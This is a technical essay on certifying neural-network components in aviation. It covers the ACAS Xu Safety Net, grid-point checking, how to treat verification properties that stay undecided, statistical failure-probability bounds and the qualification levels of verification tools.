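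A verifier can also run during operation. In *Case Study* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), a small simulated robot switched between its neural controller and an obstacle-avoidance controller based on a verification tool's results as it drove. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that checks the states a system could soon reach, early enough to trigger a fail-safe before the system leaves the certified region. Checking only the small region around the current state helps keep bounds tight, but the time limit is strict. ACAS X issues an advisory about once a second, so a check that hasn't finished by then has to count as failed. The verifier would also become part of the airborne software, so the applicant would have to develop it under DO-178C instead of qualifying it as a tool.

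A guard can be too cautious. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes the extreme case, a monitor so strict that every input triggers a warning, which makes the network safe but its performance bad. In the distance example, a guard on 50 to 100 km would be active 90% of the time, so the network would rarely be used. A guard on 0.1 to 0.5 km would be active only 0.001% of the time, but those are the encounters where a crude fallback is least acceptable.

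### The ACAS Xu Safety Net

ACAS Xu has an excellent fallback in the original lookup table, which its networks compress. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey et al., 2021) describes a design, now known as a Safety Net, that uses the networks for most inputs and a small extract of the table for the rest.

They first divided the input space into boxes whose edges are the input values listed in the table. To limit the work, they considered only encounters in which the aircraft have already lost vertical separation, and fixed the speeds at 438 feet per second for the aircraft itself and 414 for the intruder. That left three inputs (the distance and two angles) and 304,000 boxes.

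For each box $B$, they collected the advisories that the table gives at the corners and asked whether the network could return any other advisory inside the box. The network passes if

$$\text{advisories}_{\text{network}}(B) \subseteq \text{advisories}_{\text{table}}(B).$$

In 87% of the boxes, the table allows only one advisory. The other boxes lie where the table's advisory changes, and there the network may return any advisory the table gives at the box's corners.

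DeepPoly checked every box first, which took about 15 minutes per network. Two slower solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then took two to three days to process the boxes it left undecided. DeepPoly tended to leave boxes undecided where the scores of different advisories are close together, and these boxes were mostly in areas where ACAS Xu orders the aircraft to turn.

Every box that was still unconfirmed went into the Safety Net with its entries from the original table. In flight, a check module first looks for the current input among the stored boxes. If it finds one, the system returns the table's advisory, and otherwise it runs the network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* gives these figures for the two best configurations:

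| Network layers | Agreement with the table | Size of the networks | Stored table extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal width | 95.4% | 122 MB | 162 kB |
| Decreasing width | 95.8% | 218 MB | 39 kB |

The full table needs about 4 GB. The agreement rates are ordinary accuracy figures, so the missing 4% or 5% is not the share of undecided cases. The rates compare single advisories, whereas a box near a change of advice accepts more than one. A box takes 24 bytes to describe (two opposite corners, three coordinates each, four bytes per number), so 162 kB would correspond to about 6,750 boxes, or 2.2% of the total, and 39 kB to about 0.5%. In the text of the 2021 paper, both extracts are only about 4 kB, but on either figure they are much smaller than the networks.

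These sizes are this small only because both speeds are fixed. If both could vary, there would be about 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many, and each would need 40 bytes. If the same share stayed unconfirmed, the 162 kB would grow to about 33 MB. Damour and colleagues chose their pair of speeds because it is the worst case most of the time, but that doesn't prove anything about the other speeds.

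### Why an undecided box costs memory and not safety

If no solver can decide a box, the applicant can store it so that the aircraft receives the table's advisory there. This prevents a wrong advisory if the network would have disagreed with the table; otherwise it wastes only 24 bytes. The applicant therefore never needs to know whether the network agrees with the table in that box.

The applicant can then weigh the memory needed to store the undecided cells against the computing time needed to resolve them. In Ducoffe's figures for three networks on 304,000 cells, the fast method alone failed to prove between 16% and 30% of them. Storing all the unproven cells would take between 1.2 and 2.2 MB, so days of running the slow solvers would save only a megabyte or two for this slice of the problem. If the same shares held for all speeds, storage would take roughly 240 to 440 MB. *On the Applicability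 of Safety Nets* gives 512 MB as the capacity of a current flight computer, so the slow solvers would probably be worth running in that case.

A false proof remains just as dangerous, because it removes a box from the extract and the software then uses the network's output for that box. The design may also change how the applicant has to qualify the verifier, because the verifier's verdicts determine which table entries go into the airborne software. An authority could reasonably apply criterion 1, which can require qualification up to TQL-1. To avoid that, the applicant would need an independent check of the list of omitted boxes.

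The rest of the argument concerns conventional parts: the table, the check module and the switch between them. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) arranged the evidence for ACAS Xu into a structured argument for the coming industry standard. They worked from an unfinished draft of the standard and presented the result as their own interpretation.

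### Checking grid points instead of boxes

In August 2026, researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) published *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the systematic study cited earlier. It applies the Safety Net design to HCAS and to VCAS, a similar system that advises pilots to climb or descend. The researchers ran each network at every grid point of the table, without using a verifier, and stored the points where it gave the wrong advisory. Running a network on one input always produces an answer, so no case can remain undecided.

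| System | Networks | Grid points per network | Correct without the table | Size of networks | Stored points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 40 | 53,792 | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| VCAS | 9 | 4,053,465 | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A more compact file format would reduce the VCAS total to an estimated 20 MiB. Computing an advisory takes less than 50 microseconds on average on an ordinary processor. Because every error is stored, the system agrees with the table at every grid point, and the DLR study argues that this meets EASA's objective on generalization more strongly than any statistical bound could. Even a poor network would pass, but it would need a larger extract.

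The sweep gives no information about the network's output between the grid points, where it could in principle be any advisory. The DLR design therefore rounds each measured state to the nearest grid point before it consults the extract or the network, so the network receives only inputs that have been checked.

HCAS has 41 grid values for the full circle of bearings, or one every 9 degrees if they are evenly spaced, so rounding can change an intruder's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. If the intruder is 5,000 feet away, that shifts its position sideways by about 390 feet.

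Rounding also changes when the advice switches. The original tables interpolate between grid points. Suppose "clear of conflict" scores 10 and "strong left" scores 6 at one point, they score 0 and 8 at the next, and the higher score wins. With interpolation, the scores are equal a third of the way across, and the advice switches to "strong left" there. With rounding, it doesn't switch until halfway. The two systems therefore give different advice over a sixth of the gap, even though they agree at both grid points.

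Damour and colleagues' boxes don't settle that question either, since a box with both advisories at its corners accepts both. But their proofs cover the network's response to the actual measurement anywhere in a confirmed box. The DLR guarantee depends on the rounding step and would no longer hold if someone removed that step to make the advice smoother. The DLR researchers leave an extension to continuous regions for future work.

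Storage may be the harder problem for the point-by-point method. The study estimates that the full ACAS Xu specification would need about 1.2 billion grid points per network. Checking them at 20 microseconds each would take less than seven hours. But if the network erred on 0.35% of the points, as in HCAS, the extract would hold 4.2 million points. At 21 bytes each (five coordinates and an advisory), that is 88 MB per network and 3.5 GB for 40 networks, nearly as much as the reduced table the networks were supposed to replace.

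### Networks that read camera images

A Safety Net needs a reference function that everyone already trusts and that the aircraft can partly store on board, as well as few enough inputs to divide the input space into boxes or grid points. Camera-based networks have no such reference function and too many inputs.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report sponsored by the FAA, studies a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. The assumed software level is A. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance and heading from camera images. No table lists the correct answer for every possible image, and the network would be unnecessary if a conventional program could compute that answer reliably.

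A network can also have too many inputs for its input space to be split into boxes. The toy-road network of Bukhari and colleagues is small, but it takes images of 12,544 pixels. Splitting each pixel's range once would produce about $10^{3776}$ boxes. They also had trouble getting a verdict. One verifier returned "unknown", two did not support the network's operations, and a fourth stopped with an error.

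A partial workaround is to avoid feeding camera images directly to the network that chooses the robot's actions. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) split the controller into two networks. A large network condenses the images and instructions into a short list of numbers between $-1$ and 1. A small network, with two layers of 32 units, chooses the action from those numbers and readings from simple safety sensors, such as 11 laser distances. They verify only the small network, and they require it to be safe for every possible value of the numbers from the large one. If the large network misreads an image, the error therefore can't cause an unsafe action in the certified region.

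Outside that region, a shield checks each action. Corsi and colleagues bound how often the robot will be there:

$$\text{share of time outside} \;\le\; \bar d \times (\text{uncertified share of the input volume}),$$

where $\bar d$ is the highest density with which the robot visits any state, relative to visiting all states equally. If 2% of the volume is uncertified and the robot visits no state more than five times as densely as average, it spends at most 10% of its time there. This links the undecided volume to operating probability without a full model of operations, though the applicant still has to justify a value for $\bar d$.

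The robots had no safety violations in any of the test environments. But the tool that Corsi and colleagues used guarantees only that, with a stated probability, at most a stated fraction of the certified region is unsafe. An aviation applicant would have to replace the tool with a sound verifier or present the result as statistical evidence. The method also works only for requirements that engineers can express in terms of the safety sensors, such as keeping a minimum distance from obstacles. It would not work for staying on a painted centre line if only the camera can detect the paint.

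## How much credit a partly decided set of properties can support

Some properties may stay undecided in conditions where the aircraft has no fallback, even after the applicant has tried longer runs and other tools. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists the kinds of evidence a learned component needs but leaves open how much is enough at a given level of criticality. An authority could refuse credit for every undecided property, accept tests where proofs are missing, or accept a calculated limit on the probability of failure, in which the undecided region counts against the applicant.

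### Credit for each property separately

If the verifier has covered only 98% of a property's region, the property remains unproved, and so does any requirement that depends on it. On this view, the applicant gets credit for the 940 proved properties but still has to deal with the other 60 before claiming that the network meets its requirements.

In *Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson ask for evidence that covers all the requirements and operating conditions of the intended use, with its limitations clearly identified. Paul and colleagues' safety argument for a runway alignment system is built from premises and is complete only when engineers have verified each one separately.

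The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to estimate how often the aircraft will enter a region. An applicant also gains nothing by leaving the hardest properties undecided. But the rule treats a region the fleet enters once in a billion flights the same as one it enters every day.

It also leaves open what counts as dealing with a property, which need not mean proving that the network satisfies it. Paul and colleagues treat any wrong output that could contribute to a hazard as a failure condition, which engineers may handle in the network's own software component or downstream of it. A network can't detect its own error on an unfamiliar image, so their design has three separate perception subsystems, and the flight management system compares their results. An applicant could deal with an undecided property in the same way, by assuming the network violates it and showing that another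 component catches the error. However, three similar networks may all be wrong about the same foggy image, so the applicant would need evidence that they aren't.

### Proofs for some inputs and tests for the rest

Engineers already combine proofs and tests for ordinary software, and DO-333 allows them to apply formal methods to part of the work. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes how Airbus replaced some unit tests (tests of single functions) with proofs for software on the A380, A350 and A400M. An engineer writes down what each function must do, and a tool tries to prove that the code does it. Airbus still tests how the functions work together, because the higher-level requirements are written only in ordinary language.

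The Airbus precedent is weaker than it seems, because Airbus decided in advance which activity each method would cover, whereas the applicant's 50 properties are the ones on which the verifier failed. Dassault-Aviation's experiments with flight control software are closer to the applicant's position. One tool proved about 85% of a few hundred assertions, but a second tool proved the rest by a different method, so Dassault had none left to test. It had already judged that tests for these assertions would be costly and inconclusive.

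To make a claim about inputs between the tested ones, the applicant needs either a proof that connects them to the tested inputs or a statistical argument. *Combining Testing and Proof to Gain High Assurance in Software* (Bishop, Bloomfield and Cyra, 2013) takes the first approach by proving that a function is monotonic, then testing it at selected inputs. Between two tested inputs, a monotonic function stays between the two tested outputs, so its error there can't exceed the difference between them. If the test inputs are chosen to space the outputs evenly, 101 tests guarantee an accuracy of 1% of the output range everywhere.

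For the two-ReLU network, a million tests alone would not prove $y \le 0.6$, but one test is enough once the applicant has proved that the output $y$ never falls as $x$ increases. The output has this property because it is flat, then rises, then is flat again. A test at $x = 1$ gives $y = 0.5$, so $y \le 0.5$ for every input.

The method works only if some helpful property is easier to prove than the undecided one. Monotonicity often doesn't hold. The braking-distance network, for example, violates it in 1.39% to 1.61% of scenarios. The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of inputs. If a function of one input needs $k$ tests, Bishop and colleagues' general formula gives about $(nk)^n$ tests for $n$ inputs, or about $3 \times 10^{13}$ for five inputs and $k = 101$.

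### A limit on the probability of failure

Without a connecting proof, tests in the undecided region support only a statistical claim. A demand is one use of the system, such as one encounter with another aircraft. Every possible demand falls in the proved region $P$, the violated region $V$ or the undecided region $U$. The probabilities that the next demand in service falls in these regions are $\pi(P)$, $\pi(V)$ and $\pi(U)$.

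If failure means breaking the property, no demand in $P$ fails. Assume pessimistically that every demand in $V$ fails, and let $q$ be an upper limit on the failure rate in $U$. Then

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \;\le\; \pi(P)\cdot 0 + \pi(V)\cdot 1 + \pi(U)\cdot q \;=\; \pi(V) + \pi(U)\,q.$$

Before any tests, $q = 1$, and the whole undecided region counts as failure. Now suppose the applicant draws $n$ demands at random from $U$, in the proportions in which they occur in service, and the network handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate in $U$ were $q$, the chance of that result would be $(1-q)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% confidence limit:

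$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The table takes $\pi(V) = 0$ and $\pi(U) = 0.02$.

| Failure-free tests in $U$ | Limit on $q$ | Limit on failure probability per demand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.02 |
| 300 | 0.01 | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 30,000 | $10^{-4}$ | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| $6 \times 10^7$ | $5 \times 10^{-8}$ | $10^{-9}$ |

The last row uses aviation's number for catastrophic failures. That requirement is per flight hour, so the applicant would have to convert between hours and demands.

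Without any proofs, a claim of $10^{-9}$ would take $3 \times 10^9$ tests across the whole domain. The proofs make 98% of these tests unnecessary, because 98% of randomly chosen demands would fall in $P$, where the answer is already known. In general, the applicant needs $3\pi(U)$ divided by the target, so halving the undecided probability halves the number of tests. An applicant who could run only 30,000 tests would have to reduce $\pi(U)$ to $10^{-5}$ to support a claim of $10^{-9}$.

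Tests can't reduce the term for $V$. If $\pi(V)$ is $10^{-6}$, the limit stays above $10^{-6}$ no matter how many tests pass outside $V$, so the applicant has to correct the network or contain the region.

### What the calculation assumes

The applicant has to know the operating profile, which is how often each kind of demand occurs. If 10% of the aircraft's demands fall in $U$ instead of 2%, every limit in the table is five times too low. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes how to compute guaranteed limits on a network's output probabilities, but someone has to supply the input distribution. For real fairness checks, the paper warns against fitting that distribution to the network's own training data, and the same caution seems sensible here.

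The tests must also be independent. Suppose the 30,000 tests come from 300 simulated encounters, with 100 consecutive moments in each counted as separate tests. If the network tends to succeed or fail on an encounter as a whole, the applicant has about 300 independent tests, and the limit is $2 \times 10^{-4}$ instead of $2 \times 10^{-6}$. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) treats each run of a classifier as one demand but describes independence as at best an approximation.

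Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) reported a belief in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* that dependence between demands has a negligible effect when failures are rare, and called for further study. But Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Software with an unacceptable failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of tests if its failures come in clusters.

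Finally, the applicant needs a reliable way to judge each output. If the method misses half of all failures, $q$ doubles to about $6/n$. Judging is simple for a formal property, since a program can check whether the output meets the stated condition. It is much harder to judge whether an advisory was right, or whether a network located the runway correctly in a photograph. Running a small network $6 \times 10^7$ times at 20 microseconds each takes only 20 minutes, so realistic scenarios and reliable judgements are harder to obtain than the runs themselves.

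The zero for the proved region is also an assumption, because the verifier may have a bug or the property may not capture what safety requires. If the applicant puts the chance of such a mistake at 1 in 10,000 and assumes the worst if there is one, the overall claim can't go below $10^{-4}$. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, report that British assessors commonly accept no probabilistic claim below about $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ for any system, because some doubt about the top-level requirements always remains. The $10^{-9}$ in the table assumes everything else is right, so an authority would have good reason not to accept it as a claim about the aircraft.

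### Why undecided cases are not a random sample

The applicant can't use the refutation rate among decided properties to avoid testing the undecided ones, because the verifier didn't leave those undecided at random. The verifier decided 950 of the 1,000 properties and refuted 10, or about 1%. If the 50 undecided properties were false equally often, the applicant could expect at most one false property among them.

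A property's margin is the limit minus the true maximum output, so a false property has a negative margin. A verifier whose bounds are too high by $g$ can prove only properties with a margin above $g$. A search that misses violations smaller than $h$ can refute only properties with a margin below $-h$. The undecided properties have margins between $-h$ and $g$. If those margins are evenly spread, a fraction $h/(g+h)$ of the undecided properties are false.

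| Excess in the bounds, $g$ | Largest violation the search misses, $h$ | False share of undecided properties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 90% |

This model is crude, since real tools have no fixed $g$ or $h$. It implies that if an applicant switches to a verifier with tighter bounds and keeps the same search, fewer properties stay undecided, but a larger share of the undecided ones are false.

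Earlier experiments are consistent with this. DeepPoly tended to leave ACAS Xu boxes undecided where the scores of different advisories were close. PyRAT's undecided properties were all true in the logic puzzle benchmark, where violations were easy to find and proofs were hard, but nearly all false in SoundnessBench, where violations were hard to find.

The shortcut of applying the failure rate among decided properties to the undecided ones can also be far too pessimistic. In the experiment with 200 handwritten digits, CROWN and a search for counterexamples decided 49 pictures, 47 of which failed. Branch and bound then proved at least 92% of the 151 undecided pictures robust.

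A better approach is to choose 20 of the 50 undecided properties at random and settle all of them, however much work that takes. If all 20 are true, the applicant can be 95% confident that no more than 5 of the original 50 are false. If 6 were false, a random sample of 20 would miss them all less than 4% of the time. The applicant must not replace a sampled property that times out again with an easier one, because that would bring back the original bias. A favourable result limits only the number of false properties, so the applicant still needs $\pi(U)$ to work out how often the aircraft would meet them.

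### Proofs around test points

The calculation also depends on what the verifier has proved. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the possible inputs lie on a line. A verifier proves that the network's label stays constant on a short interval around each sampled point. If those intervals cover all but 2% of the line, and every input is equally likely, the network's error rate is at most 2%. This bound assumes that the network labels the sampled points correctly, that the true label doesn't change within an interval, and that the verifier is sound.

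With more inputs, the intervals become boxes that cover far less of the input space. If every input has a range of length 1, a box that extends 0.1 in each direction covers a fifth of the space when there is one input. With the five inputs of ACAS Xu, it covers $0.2^5$, or 0.032%, and 1,000 such boxes could cover at most 32%. If the boxes extend only 0.01, 1,000 of them cover at most 0.0003%.

For images, the coverage is effectively zero. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a proof that allows each to change by up to 2/255 in either direction covers a box 4/255 wide in every dimension. That box is $(4/255)^{3072}$ of the input space, or about $10^{-5543}$. Ten thousand proofs raise the coverage to about $10^{-5539}$. Real photographs occupy only a small part of that space, but a new photograph will almost never match a tested one to within 2/255 at every pixel.

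These proofs support a claim about the population that the test pictures came from. For the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, the applicant can say that the network would be correct and stable on at least about 59% of pictures from that population. The claim doesn't identify which new pictures those are. Unlike a proof over a region, it also has sampling error, which limits how low a failure probability the applicant can derive from it.

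A very large set of test points wouldn't avoid the problem. If the verifier proved the network stable at $n$ random pictures without exception, the applicant could be 95% confident that at most a fraction $3/n$ of such pictures are exceptions. The same formula applies to $n$ ordinary tests. Each proof establishes more than a test because it covers a whole neighbourhood, but a claim of $10^{-9}$ would still need 3 billion pictures.

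### When partial proofs raise the qualification level

How the applicant uses the proofs also affects how the verifier is qualified. The verifier stays under criterion 3 as long as the applicant carries out all the other planned verification.

The failure-probability calculation falls under criterion 2 if it lets the applicant skip random tests in the proved region, because the applicant is then using the verifier's output to reduce statistical testing of the whole system, which the verifier does not automate. In the example, the proofs reduced $3 \times 10^9$ tests to $6 \times 10^7$. The concern behind this criterion, according to an explanation Cofer quotes, is that "some alleviation is claimed for other objectives or activities" beyond the tool's direct purpose.

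At software levels A and B, this raises the requirement from TQL-5 to TQL-4, so the tool's developers must also meet objectives for how they built it. Cofer describes these as essentially the same as the objectives for the safety-critical software. Few research verifiers come with records showing that such objectives were met. An applicant could stay under criterion 3 by running the random tests over the whole domain, which would take 50 times as many tests.

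It is less clear which criterion applies when proofs replace tests of the same property. The verifier arguably stays under criterion 3, because it automates the check those tests would have made. But if the tests also served another purpose, such as checking the compiled code on the aircraft's computer, dropping them would reduce that activity too. The applicant should agree on the criterion with the authority before cancelling any tests.

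### Combining proofs with earlier evidence

An assessor usually has some evidence before testing begins, such as a careful development process or the good record of similar networks. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone can justify such a distribution, and one chosen for convenience may be dangerously optimistic.

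Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor, who states one or two beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most $10^{-5}$. The method then finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable conclusion. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), this worst-case prior does not represent the assessor's beliefs, and the results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference as the assessor specifies more. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) sets out the basic model, initially with independent tests.

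For the undecided region, suppose the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that its failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and wants to claim a larger limit $b$. The worst prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $b$. After $n$ tests without failure, the confidence that the rate is at most $b$ is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

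With $\theta = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, $b = 10^{-4}$ and 30,000 tests, this is 99.3%. Testing alone would need about 49,000 failure-free tests for the same confidence, so the earlier evidence reduces the number needed by almost 40%.

But if the assessor wants to claim $10^{-5}$ itself, the confidence stays at 90%, because no amount of testing can rule out a true rate slightly above $10^{-5}$. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty for a claim that software is perfect, since failure-free tests are equally consistent with perfection and a tiny failure rate.

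Their remedy is to claim "quasi-perfection", a failure rate so small that the whole fleet will probably never have a failure. Suppose a fleet will have 300,000 encounters in its lifetime. A failure rate of about $3.3 \times 10^{-8}$ per encounter gives a 99% chance of no failures. If 2% of encounters fall in $U$, the simple bound would require about 1.8 million failure-free tests in $U$ to support that rate.

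Zhao, Banks and their co-authors propose using the partial proofs as the prior belief, with the unproved share of the input space as $\varepsilon$ and the assessor's trust in the verifier and its assumptions as $\theta$. They acknowledge that putting a number on that trust is an open problem. Also, if the only stated belief is that the failure rate is at most 0.02, the worst-case prior allows no confidence in any smaller limit, whatever the tests show. An applicant therefore does better to keep the proofs in the bound and apply the prior to $q$.

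Experience in service can add to $n$ after approval, but slowly, because only demands in the undecided region count. With $\pi(U) = 0.02$, the fleet needs 1.5 million encounters to collect 30,000 relevant ones. Until then, the aircraft would be flying with the uncertainty that the applicant wanted to remove.

### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby's work began with a British nuclear power station, Sizewell B. Its main protection system contained about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it had no faults, so it was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. A much simpler hard-wired system could also shut the reactor down.

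Multiplying the failure rates of two complex channels gives the wrong probability that both fail, because they tend to fail on the same difficult demands. But a simple channel paired with a complex one might have no faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect" and write $p_B$ for the probability that it is imperfect. Whether it is perfect doesn't depend on which demand comes next. So if the complex channel fails with a known probability $p_A$ per demand, the pair fails with probability at most $p_A \times p_B$, even if an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does.

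A network with undecided properties is a poor candidate for the possibly perfect channel. Perfection means that no demand leads to a critical failure, so one real counterexample refutes the claim. Littlewood and Rushby note that the probability of imperfection also depends on how much engineers have left unverified. The network fits better as the complex channel, with a simple verified monitor or controller beside it.

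The assessor must also add a term $C$ for mistakes common to both channels, such as a wrong requirement, so the limit is about $C + p_A p_B$. Littlewood and Rushby suggest $10^{-5}$ for $C$ and use a cautious $10^{-2}$ for $p_B$. With those values and $\pi(U) = 0.02$, 600 failure-free tests in the undecided region reduce $p_A$ to $10^{-4}$ and the product to $10^{-6}$. The total is then $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, and millions of further tests could lower it only to $10^{-5}$. At that point, reviewing the requirements would help the applicant more than working on the undecided properties.

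Littlewood and Rushby cite a rule for combining the confidence levels: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the applicant is 95% confident in the limit on $q$ and 99% confident that the proofs and operating profile justify $\pi(U) \le 0.02$, the doubts add up to 6%, so the confidence in the product of the two limits is at least 94%.

The original argument applies to systems that either channel can put into a safe state, such as a reactor that can be shut down. An aircraft in a close encounter has no such state, and an unnecessary manoeuvre may itself be dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby therefore analyse monitored designs separately and include the risk of false alarms.

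### Statistical certification without proofs

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose using statistical evidence instead of proofs. An authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of input changes it covers. The developer would then use a statistical tool to show that the network meets the target. The tool needs no access to the weights, so it works on any network and leaves no property undecided because of the network's architecture.

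The RoMA tool makes small random changes to an input and records the highest score the network gives to any wrong label. It fits a normal distribution to those scores, after transforming them if necessary, and uses it to estimate the probability that a wrong label's score crosses a set threshold. On ACAS Xu networks, its estimates differed from exact counts by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

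That accuracy is impressive for failure rates of several percent but irrelevant to rates near $10^{-9}$. A fitted curve can match most of the scores and still be wrong about the extreme ones, which determine rates that low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee fails when the scores are not normally distributed.

They also point out that a developer can calculate the required sample size in advance from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on sampling error, and they use $10^{-9}$ at 99% confidence as their example without working out the answer. For a sampling error of $10^{-9}$, the inequality gives

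$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{2 \times (10^{-9})^2} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18}.$$

At 20 microseconds per test, this would take more than a million years on one processor. Counting failure-free tests directly needs about $4.6 \times 10^9$ tests, because that method uses the fact that no failure occurred.

Levy and Perl's case against formal verification is partly out of date. They describe it as intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons, but CROWN computed bounds for networks with more than 10,000 neurons in 2018, and tools in the 2026 competition proved properties of vision transformers. Verifiers still need the network's weights, but an applicant for aircraft certification normally has them.

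Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, make a more persuasive case for a narrower use. They study camera-assisted landing, where most formal proofs cover small changes to individual pixels but not changes in brightness or scale. In their example, conventional components check and limit the network's output, so failing to detect the runway is a major failure rather than a catastrophic one. The target failure rate is therefore $10^{-4}$ per approach, which is about the lowest rate that Littlewood and Rushby think random testing can feasibly demonstrate. 30,000 independent approaches without failure would support it at 95% confidence.

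Even so, a network could succeed 30,000 times and still always fail in some rare situation, as long as that situation occurs less than once in 10,000 approaches. A proof can rule out such a failure within the region it covers. Durand and colleagues also note that EASA considers an estimated failure probability necessary but not sufficient, and expects other evidence about the model's performance.

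The failure-probability bound covers this approach as a special case. If the verifier has proved nothing and found no violations, then $\pi(U) = 1$ and the limit is $3/n$, as in ordinary statistical testing. An applicant with a camera-based network is nearly in this position, because local proofs cover almost none of the input space. For a network with five numerical inputs, proofs can reduce $\pi(U)$ enough that a feasible number of tests supports a claim that tests alone could not.
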